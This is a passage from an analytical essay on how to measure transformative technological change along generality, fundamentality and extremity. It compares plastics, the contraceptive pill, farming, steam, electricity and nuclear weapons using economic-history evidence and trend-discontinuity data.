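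These objections show that plastics were not trivial, but most of the contrast still holds. Throwing away a cup instead of washing it is a smaller change than moving to a city or taking a different kind of job. Plastics are therefore reasonably good evidence that a change can be much more general than it is fundamental.

The two senses of fundamentality belong together because a change in how people live has to reach a basic domain and also go deep within it. Plastics reached food and health, which are as basic as any part of life, but mostly changed the containers and equipment. Chess programs changed chess deeply, but chess is not a basic domain.

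### The contraceptive pill: narrow but deep?

The contraceptive pill has one main use, so it may be an example of a narrow but deep change. The best-known evidence of its effects on careers and families comes from Goldin and Katz's *The Power of the Pill* (2002). The paper starts from two changes among American women. Their share of first-year law students rose from 10 per cent in 1970 to 36 per cent in 1980. The share of female graduates who married before they were 23 fell from almost half of those born in 1950 to less than 30 per cent of those born in 1957.

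Goldin and Katz describe two ways the pill could have caused these changes. A woman who began long professional training without reliable contraception had to abstain from sex or risk a pregnancy that might end her studies. The pill removed most of that risk. It also allowed other people to marry later, so a woman who spent her early twenties in law school still had plenty of potential husbands when she finished.

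Differences between state laws made it possible to test this. American regulators approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960, and by 1965, 41 per cent of married women under 30 who used contraception were on the pill. But until the late 1960s, no state allowed doctors to prescribe it to an unmarried minor without her parents' consent, and in many states she was a minor until 21. States then relaxed these rules at different times, mostly for reasons unrelated to contraception. Goldin and Katz could therefore compare changes in marriage in states that had relaxed their rules with changes over the same years in states that had not.

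Using census records of about 60,000 graduates, they found that a more liberal law reduced the share who married before 23 by about two percentage points, or about three where girls had access by the age of 17. The share fell by 8.7 points between women born in the 1940s and those born in the early 1950s, so the laws could explain between 24 and 37 per cent of the fall.

To study careers, Goldin and Katz compared successive generations of graduates nationwide. The share who worked as lawyers or doctors (including dentists and vets) rose by 1.7 percentage points between 1970 and 1990, and they attributed 1.2 to 1.6 points of this to the pill. This evidence is weaker than that on marriage, because feminism, legal abortion and laws against sex discrimination affected the same generations. They argued that enforcement of the discrimination laws came slightly too late to have started the change,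 but they found the influence of feminism much harder to assess.

Later research has cast doubt on the marriage result too. Myers (2012), in *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*, checked when each state changed its rules and found different dates from Goldin and Katz for 27 of the 51 jurisdictions (the fifty states and Washington, DC). Myers also accounted for when minors gained the right to consent to an abortion, often at about the same time. With these corrections, the pill had little or no effect on how many women married or gave birth young. Legal abortion reduced the share who married before 19 by 4.1 percentage points, or by 5.5 points where minors could consent to it themselves.

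Myers suggests that the pill made pregnancy less likely for each sexually active teenager, but that more teenagers became sexually active, so the number of pregnancies hardly changed. The published version of the study, *The Power of Abortion Policy* (Myers, 2017), likewise links the pill to the sexual revolution, and abortion to later marriage and motherhood.

The evidence on education is also fragile. Deneault (2024), in *Power of the Pill?*, used Myers's dates and at first found that early access to the pill led more women to complete college. The effect did not hold up under newer statistical methods suited to laws that begin at different times in different places, though Deneault could not rule it out. Lindo, Pineda-Torres and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Access to Reproductive Control Technology, Women's Education, and Earnings Approaching Retirement*, found positive but not statistically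 significant effects on education.

Most of these estimates concern women who got the pill a few years earlier than others because of where they lived. They are much weaker evidence of what it did for married women, or for women who first took it at 25. So the pill as a whole could have had a large effect even if early access had a small one. Still, the claim that the pill by itself transformed women's careers is less secure than it seemed in 2002. A safer claim is that the pill and legal abortion together gave women far more control over whether and when they had children.

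The pill has another problem as an example of a narrow but deep change. If Goldin and Katz are right, it changed sex, marriage, education and work, so its effects were broad even though it had one use. If Myers is right, its effects were narrower but also less fundamental. The pill therefore shows that fundamentality does not depend on how many uses a technology has, but not that a change can be fundamental without being general.

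Such cases may be rare, because a change in something basic tends to spread to whatever depends on it. But many broad changes seem to be shallow, and someone who knows only that a change is broad cannot tell whether it resembles plastics or electricity. Fundamentality is therefore worth recording separately.

### Older accounts of deep change

Economists and historians tried to define deep change long before anyone discussed transformative AI. Perez argues that a technological revolution differs from a random collection of new technologies because its technologies depend closely on one another and can transform the rest of the economy, and eventually society. They do this through what she calls a techno-economic paradigm, a model of best practice that spreads from the new industries to the old ones until it seems like common sense. For example, Perez dates the age of mass production from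 Ford's Model T in 1908. Forty years later, the McDonald brothers reorganised their hamburger restaurant in California like an assembly line, with each worker repeating one step.

In *Economic Transformations*, Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar trace the West's long-term growth to technological revolutions that repeatedly transformed its economy, society and politics over 10,000 years. They define technology as knowledge and separate it from the "facilitating structure" that puts it to work, which includes machines, buildings and roads, people's skills, how firms organise themselves and where industries settle. A new technology can fit into the existing structure or force people to rebuild it. The laser mostly fitted in, while railways needed new kinds of companies to finance and run them, and towns grew up along their routes.

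In their later review, Bekar and colleagues divide the inventions that a technology makes possible into those that are useful but often mundane and those that change economic, political or social structures. They point out that some technologies lead to many inventions of the first kind and none of the second. This distinction is close to the one between general and fundamental change, and it comes from economists who had no stake in the 2019 definition.

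Leonid Grinin and his co-authors set a higher threshold. They use the term "production revolution" for a change in the basic way humanity produces what it needs. Grinin counts three: the agricultural, the industrial and the "cybernetic", which he dates from the 1950s. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone borrow the term for the first two. Perez, by contrast, counts five technological revolutions since 1771. These writers agree on much of the history but differ on how fundamental a change must be to count as a revolution.

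The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote, called the industrial revolution a "phase transition" in which "the old parameters no longer hold", much as water stops flowing when it freezes, though it is still the same substance. Earlier economies also had periods of rapid growth, but these faded, partly because population grew and absorbed the gains. After the industrial revolution, income per person kept growing. Mokyr's idea describes the depth of a change well, but it is hard to turn into a separate measure of fundamentality, because the evidence for a phase transition is a lasting break in long-run data, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone already use as an indicator that transformative change has happened.

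### Three possible tests

The other accounts suggest three tests of fundamentality. The tests are new constructions that none of these writers proposed, and nobody has validated them.

**The vanishing test** is to work out which basic activities would fail if the technology disappeared tomorrow. It adapts Bekar and colleagues' condition for general-purpose technologies, that in many of their uses "without it the whole system would not work". Electricity passes easily. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that an attempt to eliminate it would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. The pill does less well because it has substitutes, though worse ones. Goldin and Katz cite yearly failure rates in typical use of 3 per cent for the pill and 12 per cent for condoms. If 1,000 women had to switch from the pill to condoms, they could expect about 120 pregnancies a year instead of 30. The extra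 pregnancies would matter greatly to those 90 women, but most of the others could carry on as before.

Plastics, however, pass the vanishing test. If they vanished, hospitals would run out of syringes and blood bags, and most electric cables would lose their insulation. The test measures how much people depend on a technology, and people can come to depend on a new material without changing how they live, so the test comes close to measuring irreversibility a second time. The result also depends on how much warning people have, since a country would manage far better with twenty years to replace its plastics than if it lost them overnight.

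**The reorganisation test** measures the share of people whose daily work or household life a technology rearranged. Researchers might count a person if the technology changed where they spent several hours of an ordinary day, what they did in those hours, or whom they spent them with. Censuses and time-use diaries (records of what people do through the day) already contain much of this information. Farming would score close to 100 per cent wherever people adopted it, and plastics would score very low.

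One weakness is that the test counts people, which none of the three dimensions was supposed to do. Even on Goldin and Katz's figures, early access to the pill delayed the marriages of only two or three in every hundred female graduates, so a deep change in a few lives would produce a low score. The test also does not count choices that people gain but do not use. A woman who married at 21 with the pill available was in a different position from one who married at 21 without it, though their diaries might look the same. Television, by contrast, would score high because it takes up hours of many people's evenings, but few would call it as fundamental as farming.

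A technology passes **the outsider test**, which follows Perez, if organisations that neither make nor sell it have rearranged themselves around it. Researchers could look for changes in building layouts, the division of jobs and the number of management layers. Mass production passes because restaurants like the McDonald brothers' reorganised around it. Plastics mostly fail, because a shop that changes from paper bags to plastic ones keeps the same staff and departments. But the test doesn't cover private life, so it would miss most of the pill's effects. It can also give false positives, since a firm can adopt fashionable job titles without changing anyone's work.

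Whether plastics brought a fundamental change therefore depends on the test. They pass the first because people rely on them, but do badly on the other two because few people or organisations reorganised around them. The 2019 definition concerns how people live, so the reorganisation test should count most when the tests disagree.

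## How can the extremity of a change be measured?

Extremity should be the easiest of the three dimensions to measure, because researchers already have figures for incomes, lifespans and speeds, but they still have to decide what to calculate from them. Extremity could mean the size of a change, its speed or a break with the past, because its definitions vary. In 2019 Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone defined it as a large change over a short period, but they also described it by how large and discontinuous the change is, and they listed discontinuities separately as an indicator of transformative change. The later versions of their paper first describe extremity as "the magnitude of the changes in society", with no mention of time, but a paragraph later they make it depend on "the magnitude of the change relative to the time period".

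### Three formulas

Suppose a measure such as income per head is M₀ at the start of a period and M₁ at the end, t years later.

**Total change** is M₁ − M₀, or M₁ ÷ M₀ if proportions matter more than amounts.

**Change per year** is (M₁ − M₀) ÷ t. For something that grows by a percentage each year, as incomes do, the yearly growth rate is (M₁ ÷ M₀)^(1/t) − 1.

**Distance from the earlier trend** is (M₁ − M₀) ÷ r − t, where r is how much the measure used to rise each year. Dividing by r converts the change into years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting t removes the years that actually passed. For percentage growth, the formula becomes ln(M₁ ÷ M₀) ÷ ln(1 + g) − t, where g is the old yearly growth rate and ln is the natural logarithm.

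AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses the third formula. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that has been rising by 2 units a year and was last recorded at 600. Five years later it reaches 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years, so the new figure is 95 years ahead of the trend.

The formulas can rank the same changes differently. If a village has been gaining one resident every ten years and then gains twenty in a single year, it is 199 years ahead of its trend, but twenty people is still a small change.

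### Muehlhauser's six measures

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rely on Luke Muehlhauser's research for their claim that the industrial revolution was more extreme than the spread of electricity. Open Philanthropy's chart of six measures is based on the same research. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), Muehlhauser compared human well-being before and after industrialisation and looked for other changes of similar size.

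He first listed the aspects of well-being that seemed most fundamental to him: physical health, economic well-being, subjective well-being (such as happiness and a sense of purpose), social well-being (such as trust and good relationships) and three kinds of power to live as one wants, which come from energy, technology and political freedom. He then looked for measures of each with estimates going back to about 1000 BCE. He found none for subjective or social well-being, which researchers have measured only recently.

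For the rest, he chose six measures. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (De Long, 1998) provided the figures for income per head. Two other measures came from the historian Ian Morris, who estimated how much energy people captured and how powerful their armies were in the leading regions of East and West.

| Aspect | Measure | Basis for the figures before 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | Life expectancy at birth | A slowly rising line, fitted to historians' views |
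| Economic well-being | Income per head | De Long's estimates |
| Economic well-being | Share of people in extreme poverty | A nearly flat line, since almost everyone was poor |
| Energy | Kilocalories per person per day | Morris's estimates for the leading regions |
| Technology | War-making capacity | Morris's scores for the leading regions |
| Political freedom | Share of people living in a democracy | Assumed to be zero |

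War-making capacity is an odd measure of well-being, but Muehlhauser chose it because military power usually comes with other, more useful abilities. For example, a society that can fly bombs to the other side of the world in hours can also fly people and goods there. Military records also go back much further than most other records.

All six measures improved sharply soon after 1800. Before industrialisation, life expectancy probably varied between 25 and 30 years. By 2000 its peak had risen by about 36 years. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that even a universal cure for cancer would add only 2.83 years to American life expectancy, less than a tenth of that gain. Morris gave the West of 2000 a score of 250 for war-making capacity, while every army before 1600 scored below 0.2.

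As the table shows, the flat part of the curve for life expectancy, poverty and democracy is largely an assumption, so the charts cannot show that little changed before 1800. They are more reliable on the size of the later change. Muehlhauser found no estimate of life expectancy above 45 years for any region of the ancient or medieval world, so the rise to a global average of over 60 was very large, even if life expectancy fluctuated more before the rise than the chart shows.

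### Was the nineteenth or the twentieth century more extreme?

De Long's figures allow a more exact calculation. In 1990 dollars, world income per head stayed between about 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800. It then rose to 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000.

If we take income in 1800 to be 200 dollars, it rose by 479 dollars in the nineteenth century and by 5,860 in the twentieth. It multiplied by 3.4 in the first period and by 9.6 in the second, growing about 1.2 per cent a year and then 2.3 per cent. The change in the twentieth century was therefore more extreme in both size and speed.

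Measuring distance from the earlier trend reverses the order, making the nineteenth century's change more extreme than the twentieth's. Suppose income rose from 90 to 200 over the 2,800 years before 1800, which is growth of about 0.0285 per cent a year. At that rate, the nineteenth century's growth would have taken roughly 4,300 years, so the century ended about 4,200 years ahead of the trend. By 1900, however, the recent trend was 1.2 per cent a year. At that rate, the twentieth century's growth would have taken about 185 years, so that century ended only about 85 years ahead.

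Both answers are valid. Size and speed show how much people's material circumstances changed, and distance from the trend shows when history changed course. Anyone who calls one change "more extreme" than another needs to specify which measure they mean.

### The answer depends on the baseline

The figure of 4,300 years is also much less secure than it looks, because it relies on an old growth rate that depends on where the baseline starts. The calculation uses 90 dollars as the income in 1000 BCE, but De Long puts income in that year at 127 dollars. Income then fell to a low of 89 dollars in 1300 CE and recovered to 195 by 1800.

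De Long published his series both with and without an adjustment for new goods. For the adjusted version, he estimated that about three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on things that did not exist in 1800, so he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in output per head since then by a further four. The table uses his figures to show how many years of earlier progress equal the progress made in the nineteenth century, without subtracting the 100 years that passed.

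| Start of the baseline | With the new-goods adjustment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 BCE | 8,100 years | 3,700 years |
| 1 CE | 3,900 years | 1,700 years |
| 1300 | 800 years | 360 years |
| 1500 | 1,100 years | 490 years |

The highest of the eight answers is more than twenty times the lowest, though all describe the same century. The century was well ahead of its trend in every case, but the number of years depends as much on the baseline as on industrialisation. Some baselines give no answer because they show no upward trend to compare against. Income was 143 dollars in 800 BCE and 138 in 1500 CE, so an observer in 1500 comparing the two would have found no growth.

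The new-goods adjustment also affects the simpler measures. Income rose by a factor of about 34 between 1800 and 2000 with the adjustment, and by about 8.5 without it. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, prefers the unadjusted series. He objects that the factor of four is arbitrary, and that people get used to new goods, so a wider choice may not improve their lives as much as the adjustment implies. De Long would presumably reply that leaving it out treats antibiotics and aeroplanes as if they had added nothing beyond their price. Some adjustment seems right, but nobody knows how large it should be.

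The income figures for years before 1820 are reconstructed from population estimates. De Long noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when incomes were higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about 1,165 dollars more income per head. He assumed that the same relationship had held earlier, when more food would have meant more surviving children, and used it to calculate incomes. But the population estimates are poor too. Newberry explains that most are educated guesses that borrow from older guesses. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones joked that they had occasionally "pulled figures out of the sky", and their atlas is the source for many of the estimates.

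Newer income series do not reach as far back. Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) starts in 1 CE and uses 2021 prices. The choice of prices affects how researchers compare incomes between countries. Jutta Bolt's chapter for the OECD tested several ways of projecting incomes into the past and concluded that 1990 prices still gave the most plausible results.

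### Does the trend already include acceleration?

Even with perfect data, researchers could still disagree about the shape of the earlier trend. Newberry describes three rival accounts of economic growth. Oded Galor describes a long stagnation that ended with the industrial revolution. Robin Hanson divides history into three periods of steady growth, with faster growth after farming and faster still after industry. Michael Kremer argues that the growth rate itself rises as the economy gets bigger, so much of the acceleration after 1800 would be a continuation of the earlier trend.

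AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies a test that allows for some acceleration. World output passes if it doubles within some period without having previously doubled within a period four times as long. It passed only between about 10,000 and 3,000 BCE, when farming was spreading. The industrial revolution fails because, in De Long's figures, output doubled in the 50 years after 1800 but had already more than doubled in the 200 years before.

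Whether a break shows up can also depend on the spacing of the data. With one income figure per century, the nineteenth century looks like a single jump. With annual figures and a baseline starting in 1300, an average year of nineteenth-century growth equals only about eight years of progress at the earlier rate. Each year is therefore about seven years ahead of the earlier trend, below the ten-year minimum that AI Impacts uses for a discontinuity. Under its rules, researchers would also soon treat the faster growth as the new trend.

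The industrial revolution is the standard example of an extreme change, so a measure on which it scores very low is a poor measure of extremity. This is a good reason to report total change and change per year first, with their dates. Distance from the trend is still useful, but only when reported with the baseline used and the results for a few other baselines.

### When technologies jump

Historical data are often better for single technologies than for the world economy, which makes it easier to look for breaks in their trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, asked how often technologies had jumped ahead of their trends, to help judge whether AI might do the same. The group collected around ninety suggestions, many from the public, and studied 38 trends in 21 areas, including ship size, bridge length, explosive power and the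 speed of crossing the Atlantic.

For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or as steady percentage growth, and calculated how many years early the record had arrived. They counted anything over 10 years as a "substantial" discontinuity and anything over 100 as "large". They then judged whether the earlier trend had been clear enough for the jump to be a real departure, and called it "robust" if so. This last step removed most of the candidates:

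| Type of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 88 | 20 |
| Large | 39 | 15 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

The researchers looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so the frequency among technologies in general is probably lower. Ten events produced all 14 of the large, robust discontinuities (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*): the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile and a superconductor that worked at unusually high temperatures.

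Some of these events changed the world and others hardly mattered. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was around 400 years ahead of its trend. On many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. But its owners never filled its holds, and the ship lost money for years. The 400-year figure assumes steady growth. Grace points out that the size of warships had been growing faster and faster, and extending that accelerating curve puts the *Great Eastern* only 11 to 13 years ahead.

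For penicillin, by contrast, AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis, a disease it chose because the drug should have had an obvious effect on it. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which people often credit with transforming the cotton industry of the American South, was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend in the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. Grace did not call this a robust jump because the earlier data were too poor.

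The result also depends on which feature of a technology the researchers measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per unit of weight, but they did not clearly provide cheaper explosive power. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable was more than 2,000 years ahead in the time it took to send a short message. But it transmitted words so slowly that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, and it stopped working after about a month.

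Jumps were most common in measures of a product's individual features, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind had 4.6 discontinuities each on average, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. One likely reason is that a builder can push a single feature very far by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles high when the previous record was about one mile, but it was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city. Measures of a whole society probably change more smoothly because they combine the choices of millions of people, but the investigation included too few such measures to test this.

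A sudden jump in what a machine can do is therefore weak evidence of an extreme change in society. A lasting change in the rate of progress may matter more. Before the printing press, the number of books produced in western Europe doubled about every 104 years, and soon afterwards it doubled about every 43. Over two centuries, production would grow less than 4-fold at the slower rate and about 25-fold at the faster one. Jumps can be a sign of such changes. In 14 of the 15 trends where Grace saw a sharp change in the growth rate, at least one of those changes coincided with a discontinuity, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

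### What the measures leave out

A world average can rise sharply even when most people gain nothing. If everyone started with the same income, and a tenth of humanity became ten times richer while nobody else gained anything, average income would nearly double. The gains from industrialisation were uneven at first. Life expectancy rose in the early industrial countries during the nineteenth century while it stayed low elsewhere, and Muehlhauser thinks global income inequality rose sharply after 1800. He left inequality out of his measures partly because people compare themselves mainly with others nearby, and no long-run global figures exist for inequality within countries or cities.

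Averages can also hide harm. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed nearly a tenth of the world's population, but De Long's figure for income per head rises from 109 dollars in 1340 to 128 in 1400. Income per head counts only the living, so it can rise after a plague because fewer people share the land. Morris's measure of war-making capacity is even less suitable for detecting harm, since more destructive weapons raise the score. By the 1960s, one Soviet missile could carry more than thirty times the explosive power of all the bombs that the US Eighth Air Force dropped on Germany.

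Large harms can also be extreme changes, so a measure of extremity should include them. Muehlhauser found no setback in recorded history comparable in size to the gains after 1800. The First World War and the influenza pandemic of 1918 together killed about 4.1 per cent of the world's population, but the long-run curves kept rising. He guessed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that he would start to worry seriously about a lasting reversal if a catastrophe killed 15 per cent of the population. He added that a global dictatorship could cause such a reversal with far fewer deaths.

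Political change is especially hard to chart. Muehlhauser thought the share of people who were not enslaved might be the best measure of political freedom, better than the share living in a democracy, and he tried to estimate it. Iceland abolished slavery in 1117 and Mauritania, the last country to do so, in 1981, but dates of abolition do not show how many people were enslaved. In much of northern Europe, serfdom had replaced slavery centuries before industrialisation, and it is debatable how much freer a serf was than a slave. Muehlhauser changed his mind several times about whether the main decline came before or after 1800. He eventually gave up, so his six curves omit one of the largest changes in how people treat one another.

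The curves do not show what caused a change either. American deaths from syphilis fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but Grace notes that they fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using it widely, so crediting the whole fall to penicillin would exaggerate its effect. Muehlhauser assumed for convenience that the industrial revolution caused the improvements after 1800, and acknowledged that this was "quite plausibly wrong". Life expectancy rose later in countries that industrialised later, such as China and India, which supports his assumption. But by then those countries were also getting vaccines, antibiotics and cleaner water, so the timing alone cannot show how much of the gain came from industry.

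## How do past technologies score on the three dimensions?

Scoring a single technology is harder than scoring a century because we have to decide how much of the change to credit to it. Plant domestication, steam power, electricity, nuclear weapons, and computers with the internet are good cases because scholars have studied them all closely and still disagree about most of them. The scores can only be rough. "Very high" means high compared with the other cases. The main evidence for fundamentality is how many people's daily lives a technology rearranged.

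### Plant domestication

In 2019 Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rated the agricultural revolution very high on all three dimensions. The ratings for generality and fundamentality are hard to dispute, because farming changed most parts of life for almost everyone who took it up.

Of agriculture's three scores, only extremity is in doubt, because the change was so slow that most people who lived through it would not have noticed a revolution. People in the Middle East's Fertile Crescent were cultivating wild cereals more than 11,000 years ago. They probably sowed and reaped them for a couple of thousand years before the crops were fully domesticated, meaning that the ripe seeds stayed on the stalk until harvest. Farming then spread across Europe at roughly a kilometre a year and reached Britain around 4000 BCE.

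Farming may have made people less healthy. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, George Armelagos and colleagues compared skeletons from before and after people took up intensive maize farming. Signs of infection in the bones became about three times as common, and estimated life expectancy at birth fell from about 26 years to 19. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues combined measurements of ancient European skeletons with DNA. They found that early farmers were nearly 4 centimetres shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them, after accounting for genetic differences.

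However, bones can be misleading evidence of health. James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that disease takes time to mark a skeleton, so someone who died quickly leaves healthier-looking bones than someone who survived for years. A growing population also has a larger share of children, which lowers the average age at death even if nobody's risk of dying has risen. The evidence on height is less open to these objections, so some decline in health seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

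The increase in population was enormous, whereas height changed by only a few centimetres. In De Long's figures, world population rose from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in 1 CE. That is a 42-fold increase, but growth averaged less than 0.04 per cent a year, so the population took about 1,800 years to double.

The 2019 rating therefore holds if extremity means total change or distance from the earlier trend, but not if it means a large change over a short period. The trend comparison uses Kremer's estimates, in which population had grown by only about 0.0012 per cent a year over the previous 15,000 years. At that rate, the 42-fold increase would have taken about 310,000 years. These figures are largely guesses, but farming would still count as extreme by this measure even if they were wrong by a factor of ten.

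The 2019 rating was for the agricultural revolution as a whole, so it can't be defended by pointing to single regions where the change was extreme. Britain is one such region. Farming seems to have spread over most of it within a few centuries, and ancient DNA suggests that migrants from the continent brought farming and largely replaced the people already there, for whom the change was extreme in every sense.

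### Steam power

Steam is the technology people most often associate with the industrial revolution, yet it contributed very little to economic growth until that revolution was well under way. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated its contribution by growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its causes. For steam engines there were two:

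contribution per year = (steam's share of national income × yearly growth in steam power per worker) + yearly saving from cheaper steam, as a share of GDP

Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the income from steam engines was 2.2 per cent of GDP and steam power per worker grew 3.9 per cent a year, which multiply to about 0.09 percentage points a year. Over the same period, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in 1900 prices. Britain had about 9.66 million steam horsepower by 1910, so the yearly saving was nearly £38 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that adds about 0.05 points a year, for a total of 0.14.

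Crafts made similar estimates for earlier periods and for railways, which at first depended entirely on steam:

| Period | Steam engines | Railways | Total (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam had its greatest effect about 80 years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth buying in most places. Newcomen's engines, which came before Watt's, needed about 30 pounds of coal to do work that took 12.5 pounds with Watt's engine. The same work took 5 pounds with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth. British steam engines did not supply as much power as water wheels until 1830.

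Crafts's wider figures for the British economy imply that output per worker grew about 0.4 per cent a year from 1780 to 1831 and 1.15 per cent from 1831 to 1873. Steam therefore accounted for at most about a twentieth of this growth in the first period and between a sixth and a third in the second. These shares leave out spillovers, such as new ways of working that steam made possible. Crafts thinks spillovers were negligible before 1850 and may have been much larger afterwards, so counting them could raise the estimate of steam's effect after 1850 but would barely change it for earlier years. His figures also do not show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, since people might have invested the money in something else.

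This casts doubt on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's later claim that advances in steam power at least initially drove the industrial revolution. A technology that added 0.02 points a year can hardly have driven much. Steam power also did not make the major textile machines possible, because inventors first developed all of them for other kinds of power.

Steam's generality also depends on the date. In 1870, mining and cotton still used almost half of Britain's steam power, while farms and most services other than transport hardly used any. By 1900, railways and steamships had extended steam's effects to food prices, migration, war and holidays.

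The fundamentality of steam power depends on the country. In the United States, waterpower was cheap, but it tied factories to places with suitable land and climate. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg argue in *A General Purpose Technology at Work* that the Corliss engine, an efficient American steam engine, helped manufacturers gather in cities. In Britain, Birmingham and Manchester had already grown up around canals, and Crafts cites research that found railways had very little influence on where industry settled.

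Some of the deepest changes to working life were harmful. Kishtainy describes hand-loom weavers in Manchester who worked 18-hour days for collapsing wages after weaving was mechanised, and notes that British wages overall stagnated until the middle of the nineteenth century. But in 2021 Crafts concluded that the period is not a template for a general-purpose technology doing major harm to living standards. His earlier estimates suggest one reason is that steam was too small before 1830 to have much effect on the average worker.

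### Electricity

Electricity raised productivity in about half the time steam took. In the United States its main boost came about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, used this delay to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity. In 1900, only 3 per cent of homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machines, according to figures from David repeated in the newsletter *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. By 1929 the motors' share was about 78 per cent, according to Devine (1983).

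David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that until the 1920s most factories that bought electric motors used "group drive", in which one motor turned a shaft that drove several machines. Group drive let owners keep buildings and equipment that still worked, but they also had to keep the shafts and belts. With "unit drive", each machine had its own motor, so a factory could have one storey and lighter walls, and its owners could change one department without stopping the whole plant.

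American manufacturers built many such factories in the 1920s. Total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital that go into it) grew in manufacturing by 0.2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, and the exception, transport equipment, had already done unusually well in the previous decade. David and Wright see this as a sign of a common cause, and compare it to yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise, as opposed to mushrooms, which come up in scattered places.

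They do not think electricity was the only cause. More than a million Europeans a year had moved to America in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws stopped mass immigration. After 1920, real industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher than ten years earlier, so employers had more reason to choose workers carefully and keep them. Many of those workers had been to high school, which made them easier to train for the new factories.

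If electricity was the main cause, other countries that adopted it should have had a similar surge. Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou tested this in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, using electricity consumption per worker in five countries. Britain, France, Germany and Japan followed much the same path as one another, some way behind the United States. Productivity in manufacturing did not:

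| Country | Productivity growth in manufacturing between the wars |
|---|---|
| United States | About 5 per cent a year in the 1920s, faster than in any earlier decade |
| Britain | Faster growth, spread over the whole period |
| Japan | Some acceleration, though its timing is unclear |
| France | About twice the earlier rate in the 1920s, then stagnation |
| Germany | 2.8 per cent a year against 2.1 before 1914, a difference that could be chance |

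Ristuccia and Solomou compared 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. Electricity use grew faster than employment in 97 of them, but the correlation between growth in electricity per worker and growth in output per worker was only 0.22. Differences in electrification therefore accounted for about 5 per cent of the differences in productivity growth.

The British comparison is the weaker part of their case, because five years is a short time to look for an effect that took decades to appear in America, and these five included the Depression. The differences between countries are harder to dismiss, though David and Wright could reply that electricity raises productivity only where managers, schools and investment allow it. That is plausible, but it would mean that electricity alone did not produce the surge.

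This matters for electricity's extremity, which looks high in America in the 1920s and much less certain elsewhere, but it doesn't count against its generality. For fundamentality, the evidence from homes is at least as important as the evidence from factories. Nearly 70 per cent of American households had electricity by 1929, and some research suggests that electrical appliances later helped women take paid jobs by reducing housework.

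### Nuclear weapons

The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki less than seven years after German chemists discovered nuclear fission. The two bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. The atomic bomb was as extreme a change in what one weapon could do as any in history, but it was also a narrow one.

Scholars disagree about whether nuclear weapons were fundamental even within that narrow area. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), the political scientist Robert Jervis made the best-known case that they were. He argued that if two countries can each absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the other, neither can win a war between them, however many weapons it has. He therefore expected great powers to avoid fighting one another, have few serious crises and find little use in military superiority.

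Keir Lieber and Daryl Press replied in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that great powers did not behave this way. The United States and the Soviet Union kept competing for allies and spent vast sums on weapons designed to destroy each other's arsenals. Lieber and Press accept that nuclear weapons are a powerful deterrent but deny that a secure arsenal is easy to build or certain to last. Better sensors and more accurate missiles can make hidden weapons easier to find and destroy.

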